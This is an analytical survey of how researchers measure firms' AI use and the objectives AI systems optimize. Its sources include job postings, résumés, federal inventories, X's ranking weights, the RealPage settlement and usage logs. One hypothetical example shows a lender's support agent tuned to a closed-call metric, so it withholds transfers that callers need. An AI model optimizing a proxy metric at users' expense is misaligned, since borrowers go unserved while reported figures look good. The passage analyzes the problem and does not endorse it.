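Each skill has a score for how closely it relates to AI. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9, and Microsoft Office scores close to zero. A posting counts as an AI job if the average score of all the skills it requires exceeds 0.1. The slides for *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2021) include a posting with eight skills, from machine learning (1) and text mining (0.63) down to communication (0). The scores add up to 2.34, so the posting averages 0.29 and counts as an AI job.

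Averaging makes the result depend on the length of the skill list. If the employer had added 16 everyday skills that score zero, the average would have been 2.34 / 24 = 0.0975, and the job would no longer have counted as an AI job.

The researchers searched the job titles and descriptions, patents, publications and awards on résumés for the 67 skills with the highest scores. The share of public companies' US employees in AI jobs rose from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018. The share of postings for AI jobs rose from 0.1% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2018. Neither share rose at the median company.

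Babina and colleagues inferred what firms used AI for by looking at later outcomes. Companies that added AI staff later registered more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker and process patents didn't change. They concluded that AI helped firms grow mainly through new products. This is indirect evidence of purpose, since a firm that tried to cut costs with AI and failed would look the same as one that never tried. The result may also be specific to the period. In newer work, Babina reports that public companies that invested more in AI had faster productivity growth from 2018 to 2024, with the gains concentrated in AI jobs that build lasting, firm-specific knowledge into systems and processes.

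*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) used only job postings, up to 2018, and identified AI jobs with a fixed list of about 30 skills. It left out the information and professional services sectors because firms there often sell AI. AI postings began growing quickly around 2015–16, mainly at establishments whose existing jobs involved tasks that AI could do. Establishments that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI in this way had about 16% more growth in AI vacancies, and they also cut back on other hiring.

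Both studies cover the period before chatbots, when using AI usually meant employing people who could train a model, so hiring was a better guide to AI use then than it is now.

### Postings since ChatGPT

Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, searched postings from 2022 to 2024 for 18 terms, such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineer". They deliberately left out "machine learning" and other older terms, and their list shares no terms with the one used by Acemoglu and colleagues. A researcher using the newer list would miss the invented lender's credit modelers, who would turn up in a search with the older list, and would find only staff who work with chatbots or coding assistants.

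Only 29,587 of nearly seven million postings (0.4%) mentioned generative AI, even though the researchers chose the 595 companies because each had posted at least one such job. Computer and mathematical occupations made up 54% of the roles that mentioned it. Retail had the largest share of any industry, but that category includes Amazon, so the ranking is weak evidence about shops.

Roles with postings that mentioned generative AI also began to require more finance, human resources and legal skills, mostly in jobs outside those departments and below management level. Gulati and colleagues think employees are using AI to do administrative work they used to take to specialists. If so, postings reveal a use of AI that a manager might not think to report. But the study counts a role as a generative AI role if even one posting for it, from any firm, mentions one of the terms. The finding therefore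 describes kinds of job across many firms and can't show that a particular firm uses AI this way.

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used Lightcast's own generative AI label on postings up to September 2024. Firms that labor market pressure had pushed into more remote hiring during the pandemic later mentioned generative AI more often in their postings. A 10 percentage point increase in the remote share raised the share of postings that mention it by 0.4 points. Schubert interprets a mention as a sign of official policy and notes that the measure leaves out employees' informal experiments.

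### What the duties reveal

The number of AI jobs at a firm shows how much it invests in AI, and the job descriptions can show why. Gulati and colleagues reproduce two postings that differ in how clearly they state the purpose. The drug company Eli Lilly wanted a designer to use generative AI to create design concepts for digital material that promotes its products and provides medical information. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells risk assessments, wanted a specialist with experience with tools such as ChatGPT, but the duties that mention AI refer only to bringing it into the company's operations.

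The most thorough attempt to extract uses from such text relies on résumés. For *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) took LinkedIn profiles from the data company Revelio Labs and searched the job descriptions in professional occupations for about 30 AI terms, which gave 561,974 positions. A language model then listed the uses of AI described in each position, 1.37 million in total. Further passes removed the names of techniques and discarded entries with no clear purpose, such as "deploy computer vision model", which left about 1.1 million uses.

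For example, a JPMorgan Chase employee wrote about delivering "risk and fraud forecasting models in auto, card, and home lending businesses". The model turned this description into two uses, one for forecasting risk and fraud in lending and the other for assessing credit risk and complying with regulation.

The researchers then grouped the uses by similarity. JPMorgan's groups included financial forecasting, customer engagement, and fraud detection. Walmart's included pricing and supply chains, process automation, and fraud. They sorted the uses across all firms into 20 groups, and "business intelligence insights" was the most common in nearly every sector. Financial risk modeling stood out in finance, recommendation engines in retail, and demand forecasting in utilities. These are mostly predictive uses, which rarely appear in chat logs.

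When a firm's staff reported using AI for something close to a particular task, the firm's later job postings asked for the related skills less often. The effect was small, about 2% for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, but it came from comparing tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. Invented or exaggerated projects would be unlikely to produce this effect, so it is some evidence that the extracted uses are real.

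The shares are less reliable than the list of uses. Ten engineers who describe the same fraud model may add ten uses to the count, while a model that one person built adds only one, no matter how many customers it scores. In the education sector, the diagnostics and genomics group was among the most common because the sector includes university researchers, whose projects may never go into use. The data end in 2023, so they largely miss generative AI.

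Two other studies apply language models to postings, but for a different purpose. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* extracts three to ten tasks from each posting and rates how far generative AI could perform or assist with them, which measures potential rather than actual use. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a model found an average of 12 tasks in each of 200 job descriptions from the British civil service, while a human reviewer found eight. Any estimate of the share of tasks that involve AI would therefore depend on the model or person counting the tasks.

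### Buyers, trainers and unfilled vacancies

Hiring data overrepresent firms that build AI relative to firms that buy it. The lender's writing assistant would appear in the data only if the lender began asking job applicants for experience with it. Suppose firms build 30% of their AI applications and buy 70%, and hiring data cover 60% of the built applications and 10% of the bought ones. Built applications would then make up 72% of those in the data (0.18 / 0.25).

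Hampole and colleagues defend their focus on in-house work with a Census survey in which 49% of intensive AI users did their own AI research and development, or 77% when weighted by employment. That is a reasonable defense for large companies, but about half of even the intensive users did no such work.

Babina and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by searching résumés for about a hundred outside AI products, including IBM Watson and Salesforce Einstein. Their results on firm growth barely changed. However, the search could find only products that employees listed on their résumés, and few people would list routine software such as a tool for sorting invoices.

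Firms can also train their existing staff to use AI, which job postings don't show. Hampole and colleagues cite an earlier Census survey in which about half of firms, presumably of those using AI and weighted by employment, had recently trained staff to use it, while about 10% had hired AI-trained workers. The Census Bureau's 2025–26 supplement also found far more training than hiring.

Some errors affect postings and résumés differently:

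- **Unfilled vacancies.** A firm that can't find an AI engineer still has a posting, so postings overstate its AI work. Résumés record people who took the job.
- **Acquisitions.** A company that buys an AI startup gains staff without advertising. Babina and colleagues could count these employees because their résumé data move them to the new owner.
- **Delay.** Postings appear at once, but people update their résumés late. Babina and colleagues had data from July 2021 and used them only up to 2018 for this reason.
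- **Missing employers.** About 35% of the postings that Babina and colleagues bought had no employer's name, mostly because recruiting sites hide it.

Employers may also mention AI because it is fashionable, and applicants may mention it because recruiters search for it. Gulati and colleagues read a random sample of postings to check that the terms appeared in a relevant context, but even a low error rate matters when so few postings match. If 0.1% of all postings mentioned generative AI only to sound modern, those postings would make up nearly a quarter of the matches.

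Keyword lists age quickly too. Acemoglu and colleagues' list includes Word2vec and Libsvm, which few employers would now name, and Gulati and colleagues' list includes GPT-3 and Google Bard. Literal searches can also miss small differences in wording. The LexisNexis advertisement names "Copilot 365", but their list has "Microsoft Copilot", so a literal search would have found the posting only because it also names ChatGPT. Babina and colleagues argue that learning related skills from the data avoids these problems. This works for new technical tools, but the method still depends on four core terms. If employers asked for experience with Claude without writing "AI" or "machine learning", the method would treat Claude as unrelated to AI.

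### How well the measures agree

Researchers have compared hiring measures with surveys, with one another and with patents:

| Measure | Compared with | Compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI résumés (Hampole and colleagues) | Census survey of AI use | Sectors and firm sizes | 0.9 |
| Generative AI postings (Gulati and colleagues) | Survey of workers | Occupation groups | 0.72 |
| AI résumés (Hampole and colleagues) | AI postings | Firms and years | 0.67 |
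| Share of AI jobs in résumés (Babina and colleagues) | Share in postings | Firms, 2018 | 0.48 |
| AI résumés (Hampole and colleagues) | AI patents | Firms | 0.36 |

The correlation of 0.9 is high, but it is easier to achieve than it looks. Hampole and colleagues compared the survey rate with the share of firms that had at least one AI résumé, and large firms are more likely to have one because they have more staff. If 0.3% of employees everywhere built AI, a firm with 10 workers would have a 3% chance of employing at least one, and a firm with 250 workers would have a 53% chance. AI use in the survey also rises with firm size, so the two measures would agree to some extent even if résumés contained no other information about AI use. The survey rate came from the old question about producing goods or services. Because many "yes" rates were unavailable, the researchers counted every firm that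 did not answer "no" as a user, including those that did not know.

The scores that *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* assigns to annual reports correlate at 0.76 with the same Census survey across industries. Résumés therefore seem to track the survey at least as well as annual reports do, although the two studies grouped firms differently.

Gulati and colleagues found that postings and the worker survey put occupations in a similar order, but the posting rates were much lower, and they believe their measure probably understates use. Schubert found a strong match between industries' mentions of generative AI in postings and on earnings calls. This supports the postings measure less than a match with a survey would, because companies produce both texts and the same enthusiasm could affect both.

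The comparisons between individual firms are less encouraging. Babina and colleagues describe the 0.48 correlation between their two measures as high, but it leaves room for many firms to rank high on one and low on the other. Hampole and colleagues' correlation is 0.67, but they filtered both sides of the comparison with the same keywords, so any errors in the keyword list would tend to match.

None of these tests compares a firm's survey answers with its own employees' records or checks whether the mix of uses is right. Hampole and colleagues note that most of the technologies in a Census questionnaire have a counterpart among their 20 groups. This overlap shows that résumés cover a similar range of uses, but not that they record each use in the right proportion.

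### Patents

Patent data agree least with the résumé data. They miss firms that only buy AI, and even firms that build it mostly combine standard methods with their own data, which they usually can't patent. A bank's fraud model could therefore be important to the bank but never appear in a patent database.

Patents are more useful for finding the firms that invent AI. *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025), a collection of workshop papers, describes the economist Lee Branstetter's use of machine learning to identify AI inventions from patent text. Other participants proposed using state wage records to follow AI researchers from universities to their employers. This would avoid relying on what people choose to put on LinkedIn. But because wage records contain pay and employers, not descriptions of the work, they could show where AI specialists went but not what they built.

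## What AI systems are set to optimize

Résumés and job postings can show what a firm's engineers built, but an entry such as "fraud model for card payments" doesn't show the model's business purpose, how managers judge it, or what the software is set to optimize. The business purpose is the easiest of these to study because firms and agencies sometimes declare it. Evidence about what systems optimize is much scarcer, and most of it comes from a few unusual cases, including a social network's published ranking formula and an antitrust suit over rent-setting software.

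### Declared purposes

Of the 44 studies in Castellacci's review, four record what the AI is for. A 2022 study by Acemoglu and co-authors, separate from their study of job postings, recorded six motives for adoption. Bonney and co-authors (2024) recorded common uses, Aghion and co-authors (2025) estimated effects for seven types of use, and Arenas Díaz and co-authors (2026) studied AI as a tool for innovation. Only the 2022 study recorded firms' reasons, which can't be inferred from a type of use such as marketing.

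Aghion and co-authors are also the only ones of the four to compare purposes with one another. Such comparisons matter because pooling purposes can hide AI's effects. If firms that use AI to cut costs shed 3% of their jobs and firms that use it to launch products add 3%, a study that pools equal numbers of both would find no effect on employment.

Another limit of motive surveys is that they record motives for each firm, not for each application. If the invented lender reported that it wanted lower costs and fewer bad loans, readers couldn't tell that it used its writing assistant to lower costs and its credit model to reduce bad loans. Castellacci found no study that records firms' purposes along with the type of technology, or along with whether the firm built or bought the system. The literature therefore can't show whether firms want different things from predictive and generative AI.

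Castellacci's own scheme sorts AI uses into three purposes. Efficiency covers lower costs, automation and better internal decisions, including risk scoring, diagnosis and forecasting. Market covers applications for outside users, such as personalized offers or, for a public agency, services to citizens. Search covers AI that helps produce new knowledge or innovations, or helps develop more AI.

Castellacci applied the scheme to the US federal inventory, in which agencies must list their uses of AI, and to the World Economic Forum's MINDS cohort, whose members applied for an award:

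| | Cases | Efficiency | Market | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inventory | 1,140 | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| MINDS cohort | 33 | 54% | 24% | 22% |

The MINDS shares correspond to 18, 8 and 7 cases, so recoding one case would change a share by three percentage points. The federal shares are based on far more cases but a much cruder method.

### How topics became purposes

Castellacci inferred these purposes, which agencies did not report, from the topic under which an agency had filed each entry. Everything filed under administration, procurement and finance, IT, cybersecurity, law enforcement, health, energy, emergency management or human resources counts as efficiency. Service delivery, benefits processing, transportation and international affairs count as market, and science and applied mathematics count as search.

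Castellacci gives software that detects lesions during a colonoscopy as an example of an efficiency application, but doctors presumably use it to find more cancers, with any savings a side effect. Likewise, a program that matches faces to find suspects and one that transcribes interview recordings would both count as efficiency if an agency filed them under law enforcement. The rule can also misclassify efficiency applications as market. For example, a model that predicts when a bridge needs repair would count as market if its topic were transportation.

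Administration, IT, cybersecurity, and procurement and finance, where efficiency is the natural reading, make up 27% of the whole inventory. If the coded records have a similar mix, a rough estimate is that about 45 of the 72 points depend on the rule, because they come from the other five topics, mostly health, law enforcement and similar work whose purpose can't be inferred from the topic.

Better topic labels would solve only part of the problem, because the efficiency category is broad. Its definition covers both a diagnostic tool that improves a doctor's judgment and a program that replaces clerks. The 72% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agencies use AI to save money.

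The missing records probably matter less than the coding rule. Castellacci could use only the 1,140 of 3,611 entries that also gave the technology and how the agency had obtained it. But science accounts for 21% of all entries, close to the 22% share for search among the coded ones. Much of the science share comes from NASA's 407 additional entries, mainly research projects. If all 407 are filed under science, removing them would lower its share of the inventory to about 11%.

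Coding would be better based on what agencies say about the problem to be solved and the benefits they expect. A person or a language model could classify these statements, but gaps would remain because some entries state no benefit.

Castellacci coded the MINDS cases more carefully. Claude Opus 5 proposed codes from the published descriptions under rules that Castellacci had fixed in advance, and Castellacci checked each one against the text. A second, independent round of coding gave the same distribution. This is good evidence that the coding is consistent, but weaker evidence of what the firms wanted, because the descriptions come from organizations seeking recognition. A company that installed a system mainly to reduce its staff might well describe it as a way to serve customers better.

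The two sources also differ on generative AI. About 85% of the generative applications in the coded federal records count as efficiency, compared with four of the eight in the MINDS cohort. Neither figure is a sound estimate for firms in general, which most often use AI for sales and marketing, according to the Census survey.

### From purpose to instruction

Even an accurate record of business purposes would not show the operating metric or the system objective. Suppose the hypothetical lender buys a support agent, a program that talks to borrowers on the phone. The business purpose is better service. Managers judge the agent by the share of calls it closes without transferring them to an employee, which is the operating metric. An engineer therefore adds an instruction to avoid transfers, and that instruction becomes part of the system objective.

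The table compares that version with one in which the agent transfers a caller whenever it is unsure. In both, employees solve 90% of the calls they receive. The agent solves 70% of the calls it closes in the first version and 90% in the second.

| Out of 1,000 calls | Avoids transfers | Transfers when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the agent | 800 | 650 |
| Closed by the agent and really solved | 560 | 585 |
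| Transferred to employees | 200 | 350 |
| Transferred and solved | 180 | 315 |
| Operating metric: share closed by the agent | 80% | 65% |
| Business purpose: share of problems solved | 74% | 90% |

The first version scores better than the second on the lender's metric but serves its purpose less well. A survey would record either version as customer service, and both would count as market in Castellacci's scheme, since borrowers are outside users. In a case study of the first version, a vendor could truthfully report that the agent handles 80% of calls by itself.

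Inferring a firm's goals from its instructions to an AI system is also unreliable. A firm might tell an AI agent to avoid transferring callers to staff because it wants to employ fewer people, or because callers have complained about waiting in a queue. An outsider who obtained the instruction would still have to guess the reason for it.

### X's published formula

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, is the best-documented case, because it has repeatedly published ranking code since March 2023. When a user opens the "For You" feed, software gathers candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely that user is to like each one, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system then gives each post a score:

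S = Σ_k w_k p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of action k, and w_k is the weight that X assigns to that action. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that predicting reactions is a forecasting task, while setting the weights is a judgment by the platform. One application therefore has two objectives, accurate prediction for the model and a high weighted sum for the ranking system as a whole.

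| Release | What X published | Ranking weights |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code | Reply 13.5, retweet 1, like 0.5 |
| 2025 | Rebuilt code that adds X's language model, Grok | 30 weights, all zero by default |
| January and May 2026 | A new ranker based on Grok, then a version that outsiders can run | Not included |
| August 2026 | Production settings and filters | Copying a link 20, reply 5, like 0.5, reporting a post −234 |

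PPC Land (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January to repeat the release every four weeks. According to xAI (2026), Musk's AI company, the May version came with a trained model and a pipeline for running it. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) dates the release of the working weights to August 13. The August figures in the table come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer used AI to go through the code. Li and Gao also give the reply weight as 5.

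With the August weights, a holiday photo that the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to scores

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.075

and a post about parking fines with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores

0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17

The post about parking fines ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

#### What the weights can and can't show

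As JOPR explains, X's weights multiply the predicted chance that the viewer will take each action, not a count of past actions. Reporting a post has a weight of −234 and liking one has a weight of 0.5, which led people to claim incorrectly that one report cancels 468 likes. If the predicted chance that the viewer will report a post is one in 10,000, the post loses only about 0.023 from its score. According to comments in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect, so a weight doesn't directly measure how much X values an action.

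After computing the weighted sum, X's system makes several adjustments. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Repeated posts by the same author lose progressively more. The system can also boost a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. The reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. X's system objective is therefore the whole procedure, including these adjustments as well as the more visible weights.

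A large change in the weights may also change the feed very little. X cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and tested both sets of weights on posts about the 2024 US election. The order of the posts was almost the same under both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.995. The gap in exposure between posts linking to low- and high-credibility sources did not change significantly either.

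Changing the form of the calculation had a larger effect. Li and Gao tried 2,083 other sets of weights, and 74% of them widened the gap. They then left the weights unchanged and added a rule that holds a post's score down unless the model expects enough replies and quotes. Depending on the threshold, this cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 3–8%. These results come from a rebuilt model and simulated users, so they can't predict exactly what X's real users would see. But they show that comparing weights over time is a poor way to tell whether a platform has changed what it promotes.

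#### How far the code can be trusted

In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described Twitter's 2023 release as highly redacted and incomplete but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that platforms tend to change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated the published file once by then. Old weights may therefore show only what the system used to optimize.

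*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 release by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back through the code to its source. At 13 points, running code depended on something X had left out, including the prediction models and the real values of the 30 weights. Outsiders could therefore see which reactions the system predicted but not how much weight it gave each one. X published the weights for its newer system in August 2026.

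The audit also shows how old code can mislead. X users can buy Blue verification with a subscription. In 2023, the system multiplied the scores of Blue-verified authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025, X had removed those boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. Verification status had instead become an input to the prediction model and could raise or lower a score by an unknown amount. Someone who searched the 2025 files for the word "verified" could easily have reported a rule that no longer applied. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings of this kind in the leftover code, all of which would have looked like missing evidence about the live system.

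Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes the company's promise that people can run some of the systems themselves, but several readers replied that X could change the live version without telling anyone. In July 2026 Musk said that X would invite third parties to check the running system against the code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would be much stronger evidence of what X runs than publishing more files.

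The evidence is strong that X ranks posts by predicted engagement, because every release and every independent reading supports this. The evidence is fairly strong for the August weights and weak for the influence of a paid subscription. The formula does not show the operating metric. X's managers may have cut the reply weight because users spent more time in the app, because advertisers preferred the result, or for some other reason.

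Other companies disclose some of their ranking objectives in technical papers. The *MARS Technical Report*, for example, describes a ranker for online shopping.

The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) lists default weights for an early ranking stage of 1.5 for the predicted chance of a click, 0.75 for the predicted chance of a purchase and 0 for price. By default, the stage therefore seems to favor products that people are likely to open and buy, and to ignore price. But the weights can vary from their defaults, and an AI agent chooses among strategies for a later stage. The paper is therefore better evidence of what the system can optimize than of what it optimized for a given shopper.

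### Rent-setting software in court

Few firms publish as much as X, but lawsuits can reveal details that companies would not volunteer. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it under antitrust law, and they announced a settlement in November 2025. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said the software let landlords compete less and raise rents. The software used nonpublic data that competing landlords shared. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that some features were meant to limit rent decreases and align prices among competitors.

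The landlords' business purpose was presumably to earn more rental income, which is lawful and unremarkable. The alleged limit on rent decreases reveals more about the system's objective, because it would make the software treat a lower rent differently from a higher one. Even a complete statement of the objective could miss the problem, because the data matter too.

For example, a landlord with 100 apartments might rent 95 of them at $2,000 a month and collect $190,000. At $2,100, the landlord would rent 88 and collect $184,800 if nearby buildings stayed at $2,000, but would rent 93 and collect $195,300 if they raised their rents too. Software that maximizes this landlord's income should recommend $2,000 in the first case and $2,100 in the second. The objective is the same in both cases, but the recommendation depends on the software's information about competitors' plans.

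The settlement leaves the allegations unproven, and RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that it must also redesign pricing features. These terms are fairly good evidence that the features existed, since RealPage would have little reason to redesign features its product didn't have, but they are much weaker evidence that the features raised rents.

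The settlement also calls for a court-appointed monitor and RealPage's cooperation in the government's case against property managers, according to the Justice Department. The monitor may learn far more about the software than the public does. The cases against landlords have so far produced little public trial evidence. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reports that a judge approved Greystar's settlement in March 2026, and *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a July consent judgment for another landlord.

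Lawyers disagree about how much the RealPage settlement matters. Reed Smith presents it as a major change in how pricing tools may operate in rental housing, while Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before. If Taft is right, the case is better evidence of what prosecutors objected to than of what rent-setting software now does.

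Counting system objectives in court records would make harmful ones look far more common than they are, because lawsuits arise when someone suspects harm and has the means to sue. Vendor case studies have the opposite bias because vendors publicize successes.

### Audits and regulators' access

Researchers without access to a system's code can study its behavior by setting up artificial accounts, collecting what the system displays, or asking volunteers to share their feeds. Nearly all the evidence from such audits concerns outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one inspected source code, and that one covered news apps, not a recommender system.

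An audit summarized by Li and Gao found that X's feed amplifies divisive content that users say they don't want. A 2026 study found that the feed favors posts that provoke anger (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). These findings are good evidence of the feed's effects but don't establish what it was set to optimize. A system built to promote anger would produce them, but so would one that promotes whatever people react to, if angry posts draw more reactions. Reading the findings alongside the published formula helps distinguish these explanations. The formula supports the second, since the weights that JOPR describes apply to actions such as replying and reposting, not to emotions.

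The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic, and approved researchers can request nonpublic data to study risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer note that the law does not mention source code, although the provision for researchers does not rule out requests for it.

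These rights don't guarantee evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one over researchers' access to data. Disclosures to a regulator may also stay confidential, so the public can learn of an investigation without learning what the system optimizes. The rules cover only large platforms, so they would give a researcher no access to the invented lender's credit model or its support agent.

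### Instructions, tests and rewards

Language models make a system's objectives harder to determine, even for someone with the code. X's formula specifies how much a like counts relative to a reply. The lender's support agent might instead run on three sentences telling it to be helpful, keep calls short, and transfer callers only when necessary. Those instructions don't specify how much helpfulness the agent should give up to save a minute. The model makes that tradeoff in each call, and a new version may make it differently with the same instructions.

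These instructions are also private and easy to change. The lender could add the sentence about transfers and delete it the same day. Neither edit would require a purchase, a contract or a new employee, so neither would appear in payment data, procurement records or job postings.

The instructions may not state the objective. Developers often write several versions of them, run each on a set of test conversations, and keep the one with the best score. Suppose the lender has 100 test calls, 30 of which need an employee, and gives a point for every call that ends without a transfer. A version that correctly transfers those 30 calls scores 70, while one that transfers only five scores 95, so the lender chooses the second. Its instructions may never mention transfers, and an outsider who obtained only the instructions would not see the scoring rule that produced the preference for avoiding them.

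Training can make the objective even harder to identify. If the lender or its vendor trains the model on customer ratings or closed calls, the reward signal changes the model's parameters, and no one can read the objective directly from those. The original developer's training also adds aims that the lender did not choose. To reconstruct what the agent optimizes, a researcher might need the instructions, test set, scoring rule and reward data, which may belong to different companies.

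X's feed is otherwise well documented, but its 2025 code includes filters that rely on undefined labels. These filters can remove posts that Grok labels as spam, violent or adult. The release includes the filters' code but not the definitions of the labels or the instructions behind them. The filters' objective is to remove spam, but what counts as spam depends only on those instructions and Grok's training.

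A label's name is weak evidence of what it means. Bekavac and Mayer report that Muse, Meta's AI agent, labels some blocked web addresses as belonging to a "safety blocklist". The list includes the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press, so it may be based on criteria other than safety.

This difficulty will probably spread. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has announced that the company is working on merging language models with the recommendation systems for Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that platforms publish their instruction templates, training objectives and accuracy figures for each type of label. A useful disclosure for the support agent would also need to include the test calls and how the lender scores them.

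Model providers already hold part of the evidence, because a firm that uses a model through an API normally sends its instructions with each request. A provider could count how often those instructions mention transfers, sales targets or call length, using the same privacy methods it applies to conversations. The count would miss the test sets and scoring rules that firms keep on their own computers.

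Outsiders can also test how an AI system behaves. A researcher could call the lender's agent 100 times with problems that only an employee can solve and count the transfers. If the agent transferred only five calls, borrowers would have good reason to complain, regardless of its instructions. The researcher could not tell from this result alone whether the lender had asked for this behavior or the model tends to behave that way. Repeating the test on other firms' agents that run on the same model would help, since a large difference between them would suggest that the firms' own instructions, tools or training were responsible.

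## Correcting and combining the sources

Many errors in data on firms' AI use are predictable, because a given source tends to leave out the same uses every time. The table lists each source's main errors and how far researchers can measure them.

| Source | Uses it overcounts | Uses it misses | Likely direction of error | Can researchers estimate the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm surveys | Uses that managers notice, such as writing and marketing | Unapproved use by staff; AI inside purchased software | Adoption and the predictive share too low | Partly: the mix of firms, but not the behavior of firms that don't reply |
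| Worker surveys | Generative AI at a desk | Systems that run without an operator | Generative share too high | Partly, with employment records |
| Chat logs | Writing, editing and questions | Other vendors' products; AI in firms' own software; predictive AI | Writing share too high | Labeling errors yes, missing uses no |
| API and agent logs | Coding | Models bought through cloud companies or run in-house; predictive AI | Coding share probably too high | Partly, by comparing providers |
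| Payment records | Subscriptions at firms open to new technology | Free and bundled tools; systems built in-house | Adoption too high for some platforms; in-house share too low | Size and industry mix yes, choice of platform no |
| Government contracts | Purchases whose description names AI | In-house systems; AI inside larger purchases | In-house share too low | Yes, by reading a sample of the rejected contracts |
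| Public registers | Predictive and planned systems | Everyday chatbots; sensitive systems; most private firms | Predictive share too high | Yes, if auditors can see internal records |
| Vendor case studies | Successful and novel projects | Failures; uses that customers prefer to keep quiet | Benefits too high | Only if the vendor lists all its projects |
| Company filings | Uses that appeal to investors | Routine use; unlisted firms | Adoption too high where vague mentions count | Labeling errors yes, omissions no |
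| Job postings and résumés | AI that firms build | AI that firms buy; retrained staff | In-house share too high | Partly, by comparison with surveys |

Averaging the sources would not remove these errors. Firm surveys, worker surveys, both kinds of usage log and payment records all miss much of the predictive AI that firms build for themselves, so their average would miss it too.

### Reweighting

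Reweighting corrects a sample that contains too many firms of one kind. The researcher sorts firms into cells by size and industry, calculates the rate of AI use in each cell, and averages the rates:

R = Σ_g N_g r_g

Here N_g is cell g's share of all firms in the economy, and r_g is the rate among the firms the source covers in that cell.

Correcting for firm size can make a large difference. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27.4% of the answers to the executive survey that Allen analyzes, although they make up only 0.9% of American firms. If a survey with that mix of respondents found the adoption rates by firm size that Willison charted from Census data, its raw average would be 30%. Reweighting to the real mix of firms would lower it to 23%. The Census Bureau's respondents are much closer to the real mix, so the same correction would change the Bureau's rate by only about half a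 percentage point.

Reweighting assumes that the firms a source covers behave like the other firms in their cell. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants, and 100 of them use a payment platform that attracts owners who like new software. Of those 100, 33 use AI, compared with 90 of the other 900. The true rate is 12.3%, but reweighting the platform's data gives 33%, because it treats the platform's restaurants as typical. Goldschlag is right that data like Ramp's can't show national adoption trends without proper reweighting, but weights based on size and industry may not be enough.

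Dividing firms into smaller cells, for example by age and location as well, would make the assumption more believable, but the cells would soon contain too few firms. Goldschlag calculates that about 28% of the Census survey's state-level observations are missing because publishing them could reveal confidential information.

Weighting by industry raises a further problem because industry codes are meant for establishments (single places of business), while a vendor's customer record may cover a whole company. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Census survey leaves firms that operate in several sectors out of its sector totals. A researcher who reweights a vendor's customers by sector therefore has no matching target for many large, diversified companies, which probably have the most uses of AI.

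Reweighting also can't add uses that a source never records, such as the invented lender's credit-scoring model in a chat log.

### Linking

Researchers can sometimes find the missing information by joining records of the same person or firm from different sources. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic questioned a random sample of Claude users and matched their answers to their sessions from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

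Linking survey responses to usage logs shows that inferring people's jobs from their requests can be very inaccurate. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. This method would have missed most of the managers, who seem to use Claude largely for other work.

Survey respondents' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do on its own were also consistently higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic sees people doing with Claude. The first figure is about what AI could do and the second is about what people do with one company's product, so the gap between them does not measure what the logs miss. Anthropic notes that few people do every task in their occupation, and that the survey reached people who use AI more than most.

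Twenty sessions are a small sample of one person's work. If someone hands over whole tasks in half of their sessions, the share in a random 20 would typically fall between 28% and 72%. These errors mostly average out across large groups, but they make the relationship between a person's habits and opinions look weaker than it is.

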